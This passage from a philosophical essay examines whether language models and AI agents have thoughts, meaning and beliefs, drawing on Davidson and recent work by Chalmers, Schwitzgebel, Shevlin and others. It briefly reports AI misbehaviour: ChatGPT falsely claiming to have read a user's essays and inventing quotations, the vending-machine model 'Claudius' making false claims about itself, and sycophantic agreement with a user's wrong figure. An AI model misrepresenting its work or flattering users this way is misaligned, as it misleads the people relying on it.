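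We rarely have this problem with people. We assume that a stranger who says "dog" learned the word around dogs, and if we don't know her language, we can watch what she says when a dog comes in. Davidson therefore wants the interrogator to see the object being tested and how its answers depend on things they can both observe. He is willing to judge a machine by its outward behaviour, but he thinks Turing's interrogator sees too little of it.

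Even observing everything the object does now may not be enough to tell whether it thinks. Davidson borrows an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a man who learned the word "dog" from creatures, which we can call cogs, that look exactly like dogs but aren't. The man would say the same things as we would in the same circumstances, but his word applies to cogs, so he is mistaken when he calls a dog a "dog". Davidson also considers a computer with a camera and a program that makes it output "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. If the computer has never had anything to do with dogs before, Davidson sees no reason to think that it means anything by the sentence.

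### What we could take away from a person

"Representation and Interpretation" asks what we could remove from a person and still have someone who thinks, and what we would have to add to a computer. Davidson considers four things we might remove:

- Origin does not matter. If he learned that his best friend had hatched from an egg, he would probably not change his mind about whether the friend could think. The lightning-made creature lacks thoughts because it has no past, and the strange way it came into existence is not itself the problem.
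- Material does not matter, provided it works in the same way. He would not be greatly surprised to discover that Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, and he would go on crediting him with the same thoughts and feelings.
- Size and shape matter only if they get in the way of communicating beliefs, feelings and intentions. In his view, a state that we could not interpret would not be a thought.
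- History does matter. Nobody can have a thought about stars, squid or sawdust unless that thought somehow traces back to samples of them. An artefact can have the right kind of history, but it must actually have learned a great deal. The mere capacity to learn is not enough.

### What we would have to add to a computer

Davidson considers it a metaphor to say that computers play chess, because anyone who really plays chess must want to win, or at least understand what winning is. Either requires a general idea of winning, which in turn requires an idea of rules and of activities that people pursue for their own sake. Ordinary desires also compete with one another and weaken after repeated frustration, so wanting to win requires having other desires to weigh against it, and a program whose only aim is checkmate has none.

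In Davidson's other example, we learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. He says the computer doesn't know this because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He grants that someone could add all that. His point is the holistic one that nothing can have a single belief without having a great many.

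According to Davidson, a system must contain much of the basic information that people have before we can say that it *has* information, ends or strategies. Until then, we can say only that these are *represented in* it. For example, the calendar that the man in the office avoids represents that today is Thursday, and anyone can read this from it, but the calendar believes nothing. The man may believe that it is Thursday, even though he sincerely says "Wednesday", because he also knows what dinners are and what day comes next.

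This gives "as if" a clear use for simple machines. A booking computer that refuses a passenger because the flight is full acts as if it believed the flight was full. We can say what the computer lacks, which is nearly everything else that someone with this belief would know and want.

### Why the program does not reveal the thought

According to Davidson, an engineer who built a thinking machine and knew its program completely would not thereby know what it thinks, or even that it thinks. She could also copy a person molecule by molecule and have no idea what the copy was thinking. A program specifies which marks the machine will produce in response to which other marks, and it describes all of them only by their form. So the engineer can't learn from the program what the machine's states are about, though they may still be about something.

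Davidson supports this with a result of the logician Alfred Tarski. A language with anything like the power of English can describe its own grammar, but it can't define truth for its own sentences without contradiction. The theorem shows that meaning is more than grammar. It doesn't show that someone who knew the program and everything the machine had encountered would be unable to work out its thoughts. That stronger claim depends on Davidson's view that we identify beliefs partly by asking what it would be reasonable to believe, a question we can't answer just by knowing the program.

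In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while David Lewis's may use all the physical facts. For a neural network, which learns by adjusting numerical weights, those facts include its weights, its internal activity and its history.

An experiment that Millière and Buckner describe suggests that Lewis was right to want this evidence. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to "flip" one square, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. An interpreter who saw only the moves would have missed this. But researchers find such things by matching internal activity against facts they already know, in this case the positions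 on the board. No one would have learned from the weights alone that the numbers had to do with Othello, so Davidson's point about programs still holds.

### How far current systems meet the conditions

Neither origin nor material counts against current AI systems. They do far better than the timetable computer on breadth of knowledge. Any leading language model can explain what a flight is and where Turin is. According to Millière and Buckner, leading models also match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and on various professional exams.

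We can still ask whether all this information is coherent in the way beliefs should be. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can fail on variations of the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. A few such mistakes are no worse than those we tolerate in people. But if most of a system's answers about weight were wrong, we would have reason to doubt that they were about weight at all.

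Whether chatbots have desires is less clear. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict, so a chatbot has more to balance than a chess program does. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view that many AI agents pursue goals but most lack desires, because designers set their goals and the agents don't acquire an integrated set through learning. Davidson asks for something similar when he says that experience shapes ordinary desires. But he doesn't exclude desires that come from other people, as many human ones do.

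A chatbot limited to text is in roughly the position of the object in Turing's game. But many current systems also take in images, use software tools and control robots. An interpreter can put a cup under a box, ask a system that controls a robot where the cup is, and see whether the robot lifts the box. Davidson concludes in "Turing's Test" that a thinking artefact must physically resemble a person in important ways, but he seems to mean that it must respond to enough of the things we respond to, in ways we can observe. He notes that blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people, so the details of the sense organs are not essential.

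A system without a body can share a smaller world with its user, such as a folder of documents that both can open. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a 2025 conversation that amounted to a test of whether ChatGPT shared such a world with its user. The writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing some for a literary agent. It called the first "a stunning piece". She later asked whether it was really reading them, since it had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written.

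ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays. An interrogator who had only the replies would have found them fluent and relevant, but Guinzburg could compare them with the essays. This is good evidence for Davidson's claim that conversation alone leaves out what an interpreter most needs to know. It is not evidence against language models in general, since a system that opened the links could pass the same test.

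### Names that language models make up

In Davidson's example of the programmer, the words on the screen have a meaning that the machine did not give them. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether this could be true of everything a language model writes. They examine a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are like libraries or photocopiers in that they pass on what people know and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

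Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from human texts, just as a photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to him because the original does, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. The model's words come from those texts, and how it combines them depends on the texts being intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A program that picked words at random might also produce a sentence, but they compare that to sand the wind has blown into the shape of writing.

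Names that a model makes up are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the task succeeded, no text in the training data used it for him, so the model could not have inherited the reference from that data. In a second task, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them, and then uses the names to describe the picture.

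Perhaps human intentions supply the reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and find a problem with each:

- The people who rate a model's answers during training might supply it. But models without this training could probably do the task well enough too.
- The makers might supply it, as the makers of a thermometer intend its readings to stand for temperatures nobody has thought about. Then a model built as a chatbot would produce meaningful names, while the same model built to measure the probability of sentences would not.
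- The user might supply it. But a random process could, by luck, feed the model exactly the same request.
- The reader might supply it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising option, and they allow that someone may yet make it work. But suppose a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rained. We could learn about the weather from the frog, but its croak would not be a word of English. Anyone who takes this option must explain why the model's names are different.

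If the model itself intends to use the name for Robespierre, the ordinary theory of how people introduce names applies. An interpretationist can say that the model has this intention if attributing it is part of a good explanation of the model's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that made-up names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

The Robespierre example is the weaker of the two, because "Marion Starlight" may just stand for whoever fits the description. We could test this by asking the model where Marion Starlight was born. If it answers Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, it connects the name with more than the facts already on the page. For the drawing, we could ask the model to move a part by name and see whether it moves the right one.

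Success would show that the model uses the name consistently, but an opponent could still explain this without attributing a full intention to the model. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Jessica Pepp's suggestion that naming something new requires only a more primitive ability to have an object in mind. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the reply that most of a model's output is meaningful, except for the names it invents.

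### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even ordinary words have no meaning when a language model produces them. On their view, words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and language models can't have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that her statement is false, which suggests that "bat" meant what she intended, not what her listeners would naturally take it to mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages. A speaker's intentions about meaning can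 be implicit, so a child can have them without ever thinking about linguistic conventions.

To show that language models lack them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye look at how the models process text. Software first cuts the text into pieces and gives each piece a number, and "bat" gets the same encoding whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The model then learns to predict the next piece. The same type of network can learn from brain scans or proteins, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in it that marks its data as language. In their view, when we read the model's output, we pretend a competent speaker wrote it and so give it an "ersatz meaning", as we might to an ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like an English sentence.

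The point about "bat" holds only for the first step. Millière and Buckner explain that each piece of text starts with a generic encoding, which the network then revises, layer by layer, to fit the context. In later layers, "bat" can have a different encoding in a conversation about caves than in one about cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that nothing in the model could distinguish the two meanings, though it does not prove that the model intends one of them. Millière and Buckner also warn against concluding that a system can only predict text just because developers trained it to predict text.

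In another argument, aimed at Lederman and Mahowald, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. But Davidson's man who learned "dog" from cogs is also disposed to say exactly what we say, and he means something different because of his past. So on Davidson's view, two identical models could produce words with different meanings, and the example doesn't show that both models' words are meaningless.

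Stone and Stojnić think that meaning is "a low bar", because human conventions give a chatbot's sentences their ordinary English meaning whether or not the chatbot has a mind. When Guinzburg complained that ChatGPT had invented quotations, she treated its replies as false statements about her essay. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that ersatz meaning is enough for the complaint, but it is simpler to accept that the replies were false. If Stone and Stojnić are right, though, meaningful sentences are poor evidence of belief, because a printed timetable also contains them.

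### Whether training is a causal history

Davidson supposed that knowledge of dogs had played some role in the history of the computer with the camera, but he doubted that this role was enough. A defender of language models can reply that training gives the models their own history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that words refer because of their natural history, regardless of what the speaker knows or can do. A model learns from texts by people who used "Peano" to refer to Peano, and this may be enough for the model's "Peano" to refer to him too.

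Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor when he uses it. They conclude that picking up a word is not enough, and that the speaker must also intend to go on using it in the same way.

Davidson would probably worry instead that a model trained only on text has never learned a word from the thing it names. Most of us can think about squid without having met one because we have read about them, but we learned many of the words in our reading from the things themselves. This difference may not rule out thought in the model, since Davidson requires only that a thought "somehow" trace back to samples, and he admits that it is unclear exactly what kind of history is necessary. The difficulty is also smaller for systems that learn from more than text. A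 person who had seen dogs only in photographs could surely think about dogs, and a robot that learns by handling cups has a history with cups much like ours.

Training also weakens the suspicion that all the understanding is the programmer's. A language model acquires the connections between "dog" and the rest of its vocabulary as training corrects its failed predictions; no programmer writes them in. Turing had suggested building a machine that learned as a child does, and Davidson remarks that Turing saw this only as a way to get the same result with less effort. If thought requires a history of learning, however, a machine could not think without one.

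However, a causal history alone is not enough for thought, since a footprint is caused by a foot but has no thoughts about it. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore add that a system's internal states must have been selected because they carry information about the world. Such a state has the function of tracking a fact, so unlike a footprint, it can get the fact wrong. Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet this condition, particularly when developers train them on human ratings that reward factual accuracy, as Millière and Buckner explain.

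This is a good answer if raters reward accuracy, but Stone and Stojnić cite research in which raters often preferred a convincing answer that supported a user's mistake. Training on such ratings may select states that track what people like to hear, so we can't assume that every state it produces has the function of tracking the facts.

Samuel Wheeler applies Davidson's Swampman story to language models in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*. An accidental duplicate of a language model, which nobody had trained on human writing, would produce the same sentences but state no truths. Wheeler thinks the real model does state truths, because its designers set out to build something that gives true answers and succeeded. He compares the model to a thermostat that displays the temperature, and leaves aside whether the model understands anything.

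Every chatbot in use runs on a copy of trained weights, and that copy may never have gone through training. But its weights still result from training, whereas an accidental duplicate would have the same weights by luck. Davidson's reason for denying that Swampman has thoughts therefore doesn't apply to trained models. He could still say that a model trained only on text has the wrong sort of history, but he would have to explain why training on text about dogs isn't enough for it to have thoughts about dogs.

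## Do language models believe, or only behave as if they did?

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair a failing test. The agent opens a folder called "settings" to get a configuration file, doesn't find it there, searches the project and finds it in "config". From then on it goes straight to "config". The programmer tells a colleague that the agent thought the file was in "settings". She may mean this literally, or only that something in the agent made it act as if it believed this. Davidson would ask what the agent had learned in the past and how much else it knew. Most of the recent debate starts from what such systems do.

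### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the literal reading follows from theories of belief that many philosophers already hold. They discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a program that lets it store observations and make plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program records what each agent observes as sentences in a file called a "memory stream". The language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in the village, asked what activities they would like, and changed its plans to suit their answers.

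Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory stream. The agent plans and talks in ways that depend on what the memory stream contains, whereas a calendar only represents the date. It would be hard to explain why the agent had all those conversations if it did not have the goal of holding a party. So the agent has beliefs and desires by Stalnaker's formula or Dennett's intentional stance.

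Theories that tie belief to conscious experience, such as Schwitzgebel's, don't imply this. On his account, an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if we met advanced aliens, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would know only that they were at least borderline believers.

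In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Anyone who is sure that the villagers of Smallville believe nothing can reject the theories that imply they do. That is reasonable, but it requires a reason for being sure, and "they are only programs" assumes the answer.

### Representing the world and acting on it

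In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reach a more guarded conclusion by asking separately whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation in language models is strong. They argue that the models meet all the main conditions philosophers have proposed for it, such as that an internal state carries information about something, helps to cause behaviour, and came about through a process of selection. Much of their evidence comes from the Othello network. Researchers who read the board from its internal activity got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. A network trained only on games that began with three of them played just as well in games that began with the fourth, so it can't simply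 have memorised games.

To be a belief, a representation must guide action in the right way. Stich's stored rules of grammar, for example, are representations but not beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents impressive in this respect, because the agents break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change their plans when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, each session may start with no memory of the last, and training seems to leave a patchwork of tendencies rather than the unified set of desires we would expect. The first two worries seem weak, because an employee's goals often come from her boss, and a belief can last only an hour.

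Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to say that the model is pursuing any goal. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess with you has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps there is one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its changing answers show only that it often says what it doesn't believe. The second reply is risky because, if we treat inconsistent answers as lies, we could credit the model with any belief at all unless we have some other evidence of what it believes.

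The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence, but a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once people are using it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model still adapts to what it reads during a session, as the agent did when it found the file in "config". They compare the stored weights to standing beliefs, and the passing activity in the network to occurrent ones. This is awkward for anyone who, like Crane, reserves the word "belief" for the standing state, because only the passing activity responds to evidence once the model is in use.

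### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief", which lets us postpone the dispute. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Two engineers who disagree about machine minds can therefore agree that an agent quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and both will expect it to call Linux libraries.

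Like the as-if reading of Freud, Chalmers's term "quasi-believes" lets us claim less than "believes" does. But the as-if reading is a claim about what people mean by "he unconsciously believes that today is Thursday", and it may be wrong, whereas Chalmers is introducing a new term and makes no claim about what people already mean. Freud and his critics could all accept that the man in the office quasi-believes that it is Thursday, if that is the best interpretation of what he does that evening, and still disagree about whether he believes it.

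Quasi-belief also leaves out the as-if reading's claim that something in the man *causes* what he does. Block's imaginary machine, with a stored answer for every possible conversation, would have as many quasi-beliefs as we do. If we know that an agent quasi-believes the file is in "config", we can predict which folder it will open, but we don't know whether a single state causes it both to open the folder now and to mention that folder in its report later. Davidson's reason explanations require such a cause.

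Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that even ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He feels that the difference between ELIZA and a current model is not a matter of degree, and he thinks we must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Chalmers can grant that the question is worth settling, but he needs the term "quasi-belief" for discussions we must have before it is settled.

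A critic in an online discussion of the term "quasi-belief" objects that "quasi-" suggests something sort of true and sort of false, whereas AI systems differ from people in different ways in different contexts. The critic would prefer a separate label for each context, with a record of which usual consequences of belief hold there. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have a large core of quasi-beliefs, and that they have none in areas where their behaviour is too inconsistent.

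This objection fails against the definition, which doesn't imply that quasi-beliefs are rather like beliefs, but it is a good warning about using the word. Someone who hears that an agent quasi-believes the file is in "config" will expect it to know this tomorrow, and an agent that keeps no memory between sessions won't. People may also start saying that models have *only* quasi-beliefs, which assumes without argument that models lack beliefs, when the term was meant to leave that question open.

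### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel makes a similar proposal in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, where he defends his dispositional account of belief with an example. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but is built quite differently inside. You would want a word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is, or should be, that word.

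Since these dispositions include conscious feelings such as surprise, we can't tell whether an AI system fully believes anything until we know whether it is conscious, and Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about that for a long time. In the meantime he suggests "belief*", which drops the conscious part. A language model believes* that P, roughly, if:

- it consistently gives P, or something equivalent, when someone asks about P directly;
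- it often gives P when P bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P or claims not to know;
- it usually draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to its answer;
- all this stays fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements and changed its answer to cobalt. He decided that language models did not generally meet his conditions, although they did well on common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. His conditions are now more useful than his verdict, because much better models have replaced the ones he tested.

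He expects people to find such talk unavoidable with robots. Someone might secretly move a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room. The robot then goes to the old drawer, says the pills are supposed to be there, and calls for help. It would be very inconvenient to describe this without mentioning what the robot thought.

The man in the office meets only part of the standard for belief*. When his colleague asks what day it is, he says "Wednesday", so he fails the conditions about direct questions and denials. But if he turns down the two-day job because only one working day is left, he draws the right conclusions from its being Thursday. Schwitzgebel wrote these conditions for systems that mostly produce text. A system that can only answer does little else that could conflict with its answers, so it has little room for anything like an unconscious belief*. The programmer's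 agent has more room, since it could keep writing in its reports that the file is in "settings" while always opening "config".

Belief* leaves out the inner side of believing. The man will feel surprised tomorrow when his host complains, while someone who was secretly avoiding the dinner would not. Belief* can capture what each says and does about the complaint, but not this difference in feeling. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk and that "believe" will gradually change its meaning. If so, a future speaker may correctly say that robots believe things, without anyone having discovered that they believed in our present sense.

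### Caution about the word

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is happy for people to speak loosely of what a chatbot believes but warns against taking such talk too seriously. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says that the word "belief" is most naturally used to make sense of embodied creatures, whose behaviour changes with what they find out about the world. We can't sensibly ask a simple chatbot whether the pot is full of water, because it has no way to look. Less caution is needed as developers add images, web access and the ability to run code. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) makes the same concession.

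The agent that looked for the file, failed to find it and changed its behaviour already does much of what Shanahan asks for. His caution therefore applies less to many current systems than to the chatbots he had in mind. It is also less convincing for beliefs that people don't usually check by observation, such as the belief that Balzac was married.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) describes an exchange in which ChatGPT told him that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on the day of the wedding, it said no. He could not have predicted this particular answer from the physical stance or the design stance, so Dennett's intentional stance seems to be the only practical way to predict it. Frankish concludes that, even on this generous approach, language models have only a limited range of attitudes and perform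 just one type of intentional action.

Dennett's own rules allow this kind of restraint, since he tells us not to attribute more specific beliefs than our predictions require. Perhaps a chatbot wants only to give suitable replies, and has beliefs about which replies are suitable but none about Balzac. But then we need to know which replies it finds suitable. To predict the "no" about Rome, we use the facts that Balzac was in Berdychiv and that nobody can be in two places at once. A list of suitable replies to every question about the wedding would be far longer than a single belief about where it took place. Frankish's restraint is more plausible about desires, since a chatbot might have this information about Balzac without wanting to inform anybody.

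### Role play and the missing actor

Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. Readers use everyday psychology to follow a novel without supposing that its characters have minds, and users can do the same with a chatbot. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, discusses a stronger version, on which the model has no mental states and describing it as if it had them is only useful.

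Role play describes some of what models produce well. The AI company Anthropic once had its model Claude run a vending machine in its offices under the name "Claudius". Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would make deliveries wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It could do neither, so we have little reason to attribute the matching beliefs to it.

Shevlin points out, and Shanahan's group recognised, that ordinary role play requires an actor. When an actor plays an angry man, we explain the performance by what the actor really believes and intends. But if a model has no beliefs or intentions, something else must explain why treating it as if it had them lets us predict its behaviour so well. One suggestion is that it combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this to the Surrealist game of "exquisite corpse", in which players add to a picture or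 story while seeing only a fragment of what came before, and often produce something that makes sense although nobody planned it. This explanation fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but it fits less well when a system keeps a steady personality, takes in new information and works with others towards a goal.

A defender of role play could say that training has produced a mechanism that works out what the character would do next. The mechanism would have to keep track of what the character has learned, combine this with what the character wants, and draw conclusions. It would then be hard to say why its states were not beliefs, which is the problem the as-if reading of Freud faced.

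### Arguments that explain the appearance away

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine two common ways of arguing that language models have no minds. One points to failures, such as when a model solves a problem but fails on a slight variation, and suggests that perhaps the model never had the ability it seemed to have.

In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is to operate on his son says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. But people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although it was Noah's Ark, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. Other failures have more to do with how models receive text.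 Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor thinking. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a large enough pattern of errors would still be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability.

The other argument appeals to how a model came about or how it works, as when people say that it is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such an explanation makes belief superfluous only if it both competes with and improves on an explanation in terms of belief. It often does neither. Neurons also explain what people do, but we don't usually conclude that people's beliefs explain nothing. Learning to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may be one way of learning to reason. And since next-word prediction would explain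 anything a model wrote equally well, it doesn't help us predict what the model will write.

They allow that the argument is much stronger against a model's reports of conscious experience. Models' training text is full of people describing their experiences, so we would expect such reports whether or not the model had any experiences. Shevlin extends the point to what models say about their own mental states in general. The man in the office can't avow his belief that today is Thursday, so we have to infer it from his conduct. A chatbot, by contrast, readily produces sentences that begin "I believe", but these are weak evidence by themselves, so we still have to look at what else it does.

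Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism", on which we may attribute states such as belief to language models, provided that we understand those states in an undemanding way. They mention Jerry Fodor's theory, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Critics may ask why it matters that models satisfy this theory if it turns out to be false of human belief. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the theory would still pick out a real, though leaner, kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief". They need to show that this kind is mental. Otherwise F-belief is quasi-belief with a causal condition added, and it is still open whether models believe or only behave as if they did.

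### Belief by degrees

Shevlin thinks language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with states that are belief-like to some degree. He distinguishes "shallow" concepts, which depend mostly on what a system does, from "deep" ones, which also depend on how the system does it. "Swim" is fairly deep and "fly" is shallow, since we say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. Nausea is a deep concept, and Shevlin thinks belief is shallower, so a machine could more easily have beliefs than feel sick.

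He suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with several scales, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how widely it supports inference, and how much emotion goes with it. Human beliefs already vary on these scales. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't fit this in with their other beliefs. A chess computer's "beliefs" are useful only for chess, while a language model's cover nearly every subject people write about and can combine to yield new conclusions.

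This approach fits the mixed results that people give on tests of belief, and it lets the programmer say exactly what her agent lacks, such as memory from one day to the next. Philosophers can still disagree about which scales matter. Shevlin sets consciousness aside, but Schwitzgebel thinks a system without it could be at best an in-between case.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that Dennett's test makes agency depend on the observer. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent with beliefs and goals. We have overwhelming reasons to view humans this way. If we gave up such explanations, we would have to explain people as we explain the planets or the flow of heat, and rebuild economics, history and law. For an AI agent, the case depends on what other explanations are available. If engineers found a short mechanical rule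 that predicted every folder the agent opened, the programmer would have less reason to mention its beliefs. For List, free will also requires that an agent's beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Someone who wanted more than quasi-belief could adopt this causal condition.

### Who the believer would be

Several things could be the believer, although "the model" and "the agent" have so far been treated as the same thing. One is the trained model, which exists in many copies. Andreas explains in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a language model does not start out committed to any particular set of beliefs. The text so far narrows down the beliefs and goals of a hypothetical author, and the model continues as that author might. On this view, the trained model is more like a store of possible believers than a believer. Frankish adds that a model in the abstract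 can't cause anything, and prefers to talk about a copy running on a server.

But there may be no single running copy behind a conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that successive replies may come from data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. He concludes that the companion who seems to be present throughout is an illusion. Chalmers disagrees, and identifies what we talk to as a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which customers easily think of as one cart even though it also runs on machines around the world. The comparison shows that something can persist while the hardware changes, but not that such a thing can have beliefs.

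Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the best candidate is the character. They begin with a case where the character would be the wrong choice. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as the Ruthless Queen and he as Cadenza the Bard. An interpretationist can count two minds at the table rather than four. Callum can predict what Roberta will do by thinking about what the Queen wants, but we can predict it just as well from Roberta's own mind, since she wants to keep up the game and knows what the Queen is like. This simpler account also covers moments when the players stop pretending and argue about the rules.

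Keeling and Street think that a chatbot has nobody in Roberta's position. They find no unified mind in the underlying model, partly because several models may contribute to one character. They also think the character is more than a product of the user's imagination, unlike Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck befriends on a desert island in *Cast Away*. Two users of a chatbot can each predict whether it will refuse a request, then make the request and find out who was right. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree on what Wilson would do next. And since the character's mental states depend on the conversation, it can survive a change of hardware, much as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives as different men take over the role.

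Their argument works better for some characters than for others. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a pirate who thinks that the earth is flat, then says, "Stop there. What shape is it really?" The chatbot answers that it is round. We could easily have predicted this answer from what the ordinary assistant seems to believe, but not from the pirate's beliefs. By the reasoning that Keeling and Street apply to the Queen, the pirate is a pretence and the assistant is the better candidate for a believer. They leave open whether interpretationism is true, so they show at most that the assistant is a believer if the theory is right.

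### Conflicting characters and the divided mind

Suppose one model plays a doctor who recommends a vaccine in one conversation and a campaigner who calls it poison in another. This looks a little like Davidson's divided mind. Each character is more consistent than the two together, and they overlap, since both know what a vaccine is and how to speak English. Davidson would draw a boundary between them because the doctor's views are not reasons for the campaigner's.

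The resemblance is fairly superficial. In Davidson's cases one part of the mind affects another, as when Carlos's painful belief that he will fail his driving test leads him to believe that he will pass. The doctor and the campaigner don't affect each other, since each conversation would have gone the same way without the other.

Davidson also insisted that all the thoughts belong to one person, who is irrational because he holds them together. If Keeling and Street are right that there is no single mind behind the characters, nobody holds both views about the vaccine. The doctor and the campaigner disagree as two strangers might, and neither has to be irrational. Someone who thinks the model has a mind of its own can say that it believes one thing about the vaccine and is only acting in the other conversation, just as an actor can play both Othello and Iago without having a divided mind.

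A conflict within one conversation is a closer match to Davidson's account. Imagine that an assistant correctly works out that a bill comes to £56. The user insists angrily that it is £54, and the assistant agrees, but then uses £56 to calculate the tip. If a desire to please the user made the assistant accept the lower figure, the desire caused the change without being evidence for that figure, as in wishful thinking, while the assistant went on using the earlier figure in its calculation. A simpler explanation is that the assistant believed the bill was £56 throughout and said £54 to be agreeable. To prefer Davidson's explanation, we would need some sign that it also relied on £54 when there was nobody to please.

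## Experiments on the beliefs attributed to language models

We can't tell from one conversation about a bill whether an assistant relied on the lower figure or only said it. We would also have to ask it, for instance, to divide the same bill between four friends, state how sure it is of the total, and bet on what the receipt says. Researchers have begun to test language models in roughly this way. Most of them leave the philosophical question open and use "belief" for whatever makes a model's answers and choices fit together, which is close to quasi-belief.

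### One number behind sixteen answers

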